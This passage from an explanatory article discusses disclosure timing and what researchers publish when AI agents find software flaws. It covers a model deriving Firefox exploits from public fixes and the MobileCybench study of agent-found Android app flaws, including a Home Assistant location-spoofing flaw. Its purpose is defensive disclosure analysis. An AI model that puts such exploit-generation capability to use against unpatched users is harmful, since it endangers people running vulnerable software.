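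But the usual reason for a longer delay, to give users time to install the fix, hardly applies to Lilli, because McKinsey had already closed the open endpoints and no customers were waiting for an update. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw and normally allows another 30 days for users to install the fix before it publishes details. If the two sides agreed on the date, as Price says, nine days was hurried but probably not reckless. The main danger was that the post might lead someone to a related flaw that McKinsey had not yet found.

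In open-source software, a fix can become public before most users can install it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes published in Firefox's code into working exploits before the corrected versions reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. Keeping the description of a flaw secret achieves little if an open-weight model can work out the flaw from the fix. Maintainers can shorten the exposure by releasing the update as soon as possible after the fix appears in the public code.

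### What researchers publish and withhold

Zhang and colleagues found 23 unreported flaws in 13 open-source Android apps through their MobileCybench project. They ran the agents only against their own copies of the apps, in an isolated environment, so no real user was exposed. They reported every flaw to the maintainers, who had fixed seven and acknowledged another five by the time of the paper.

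One of the flaws was in Home Assistant, a home-automation app that can unlock the front door when its owner's phone arrives home. Any other app on the phone could send Home Assistant a false location. The researchers describe this flaw because it is already public, and leave out those that are still secret.

The researchers released the test environments and 495 "probes", programs that check whether an attack has broken one of an app's security rules, such as who may report the phone's location. They also released paired vulnerable and repaired versions for five flaws that were already public. They withheld the agents' exploits and run records. They also withheld the remaining pairs, which they plan to release as fixes become available.

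This gives outsiders much more to check than CodeWall's posts do. Another team can run its own agents on the same apps and use the probes to judge the results, without receiving a working exploit. Maintainers can also run a reported exploit against the probes to see whether it breaks a rule they care about. That could save some of the time they now spend on plausible but false reports, although the researchers took about 30 hours per app to write the probes.

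The release still carries some risk. The paper lists how many flaws the agents detected in each app, which an attacker could use to choose where to look, and an attacker can run an agent in the published environments as easily as a researcher can. The agents often found the same flaws. All five detected the same 4 of the 19 flaws that the researchers could match to successful runs, and three flaws accounted for 57 of those 124 runs. Someone with a similar agent could probably find the easier ones again. Withholding the exploits gives maintainers extra time to fix those flaws, but perhaps not much.
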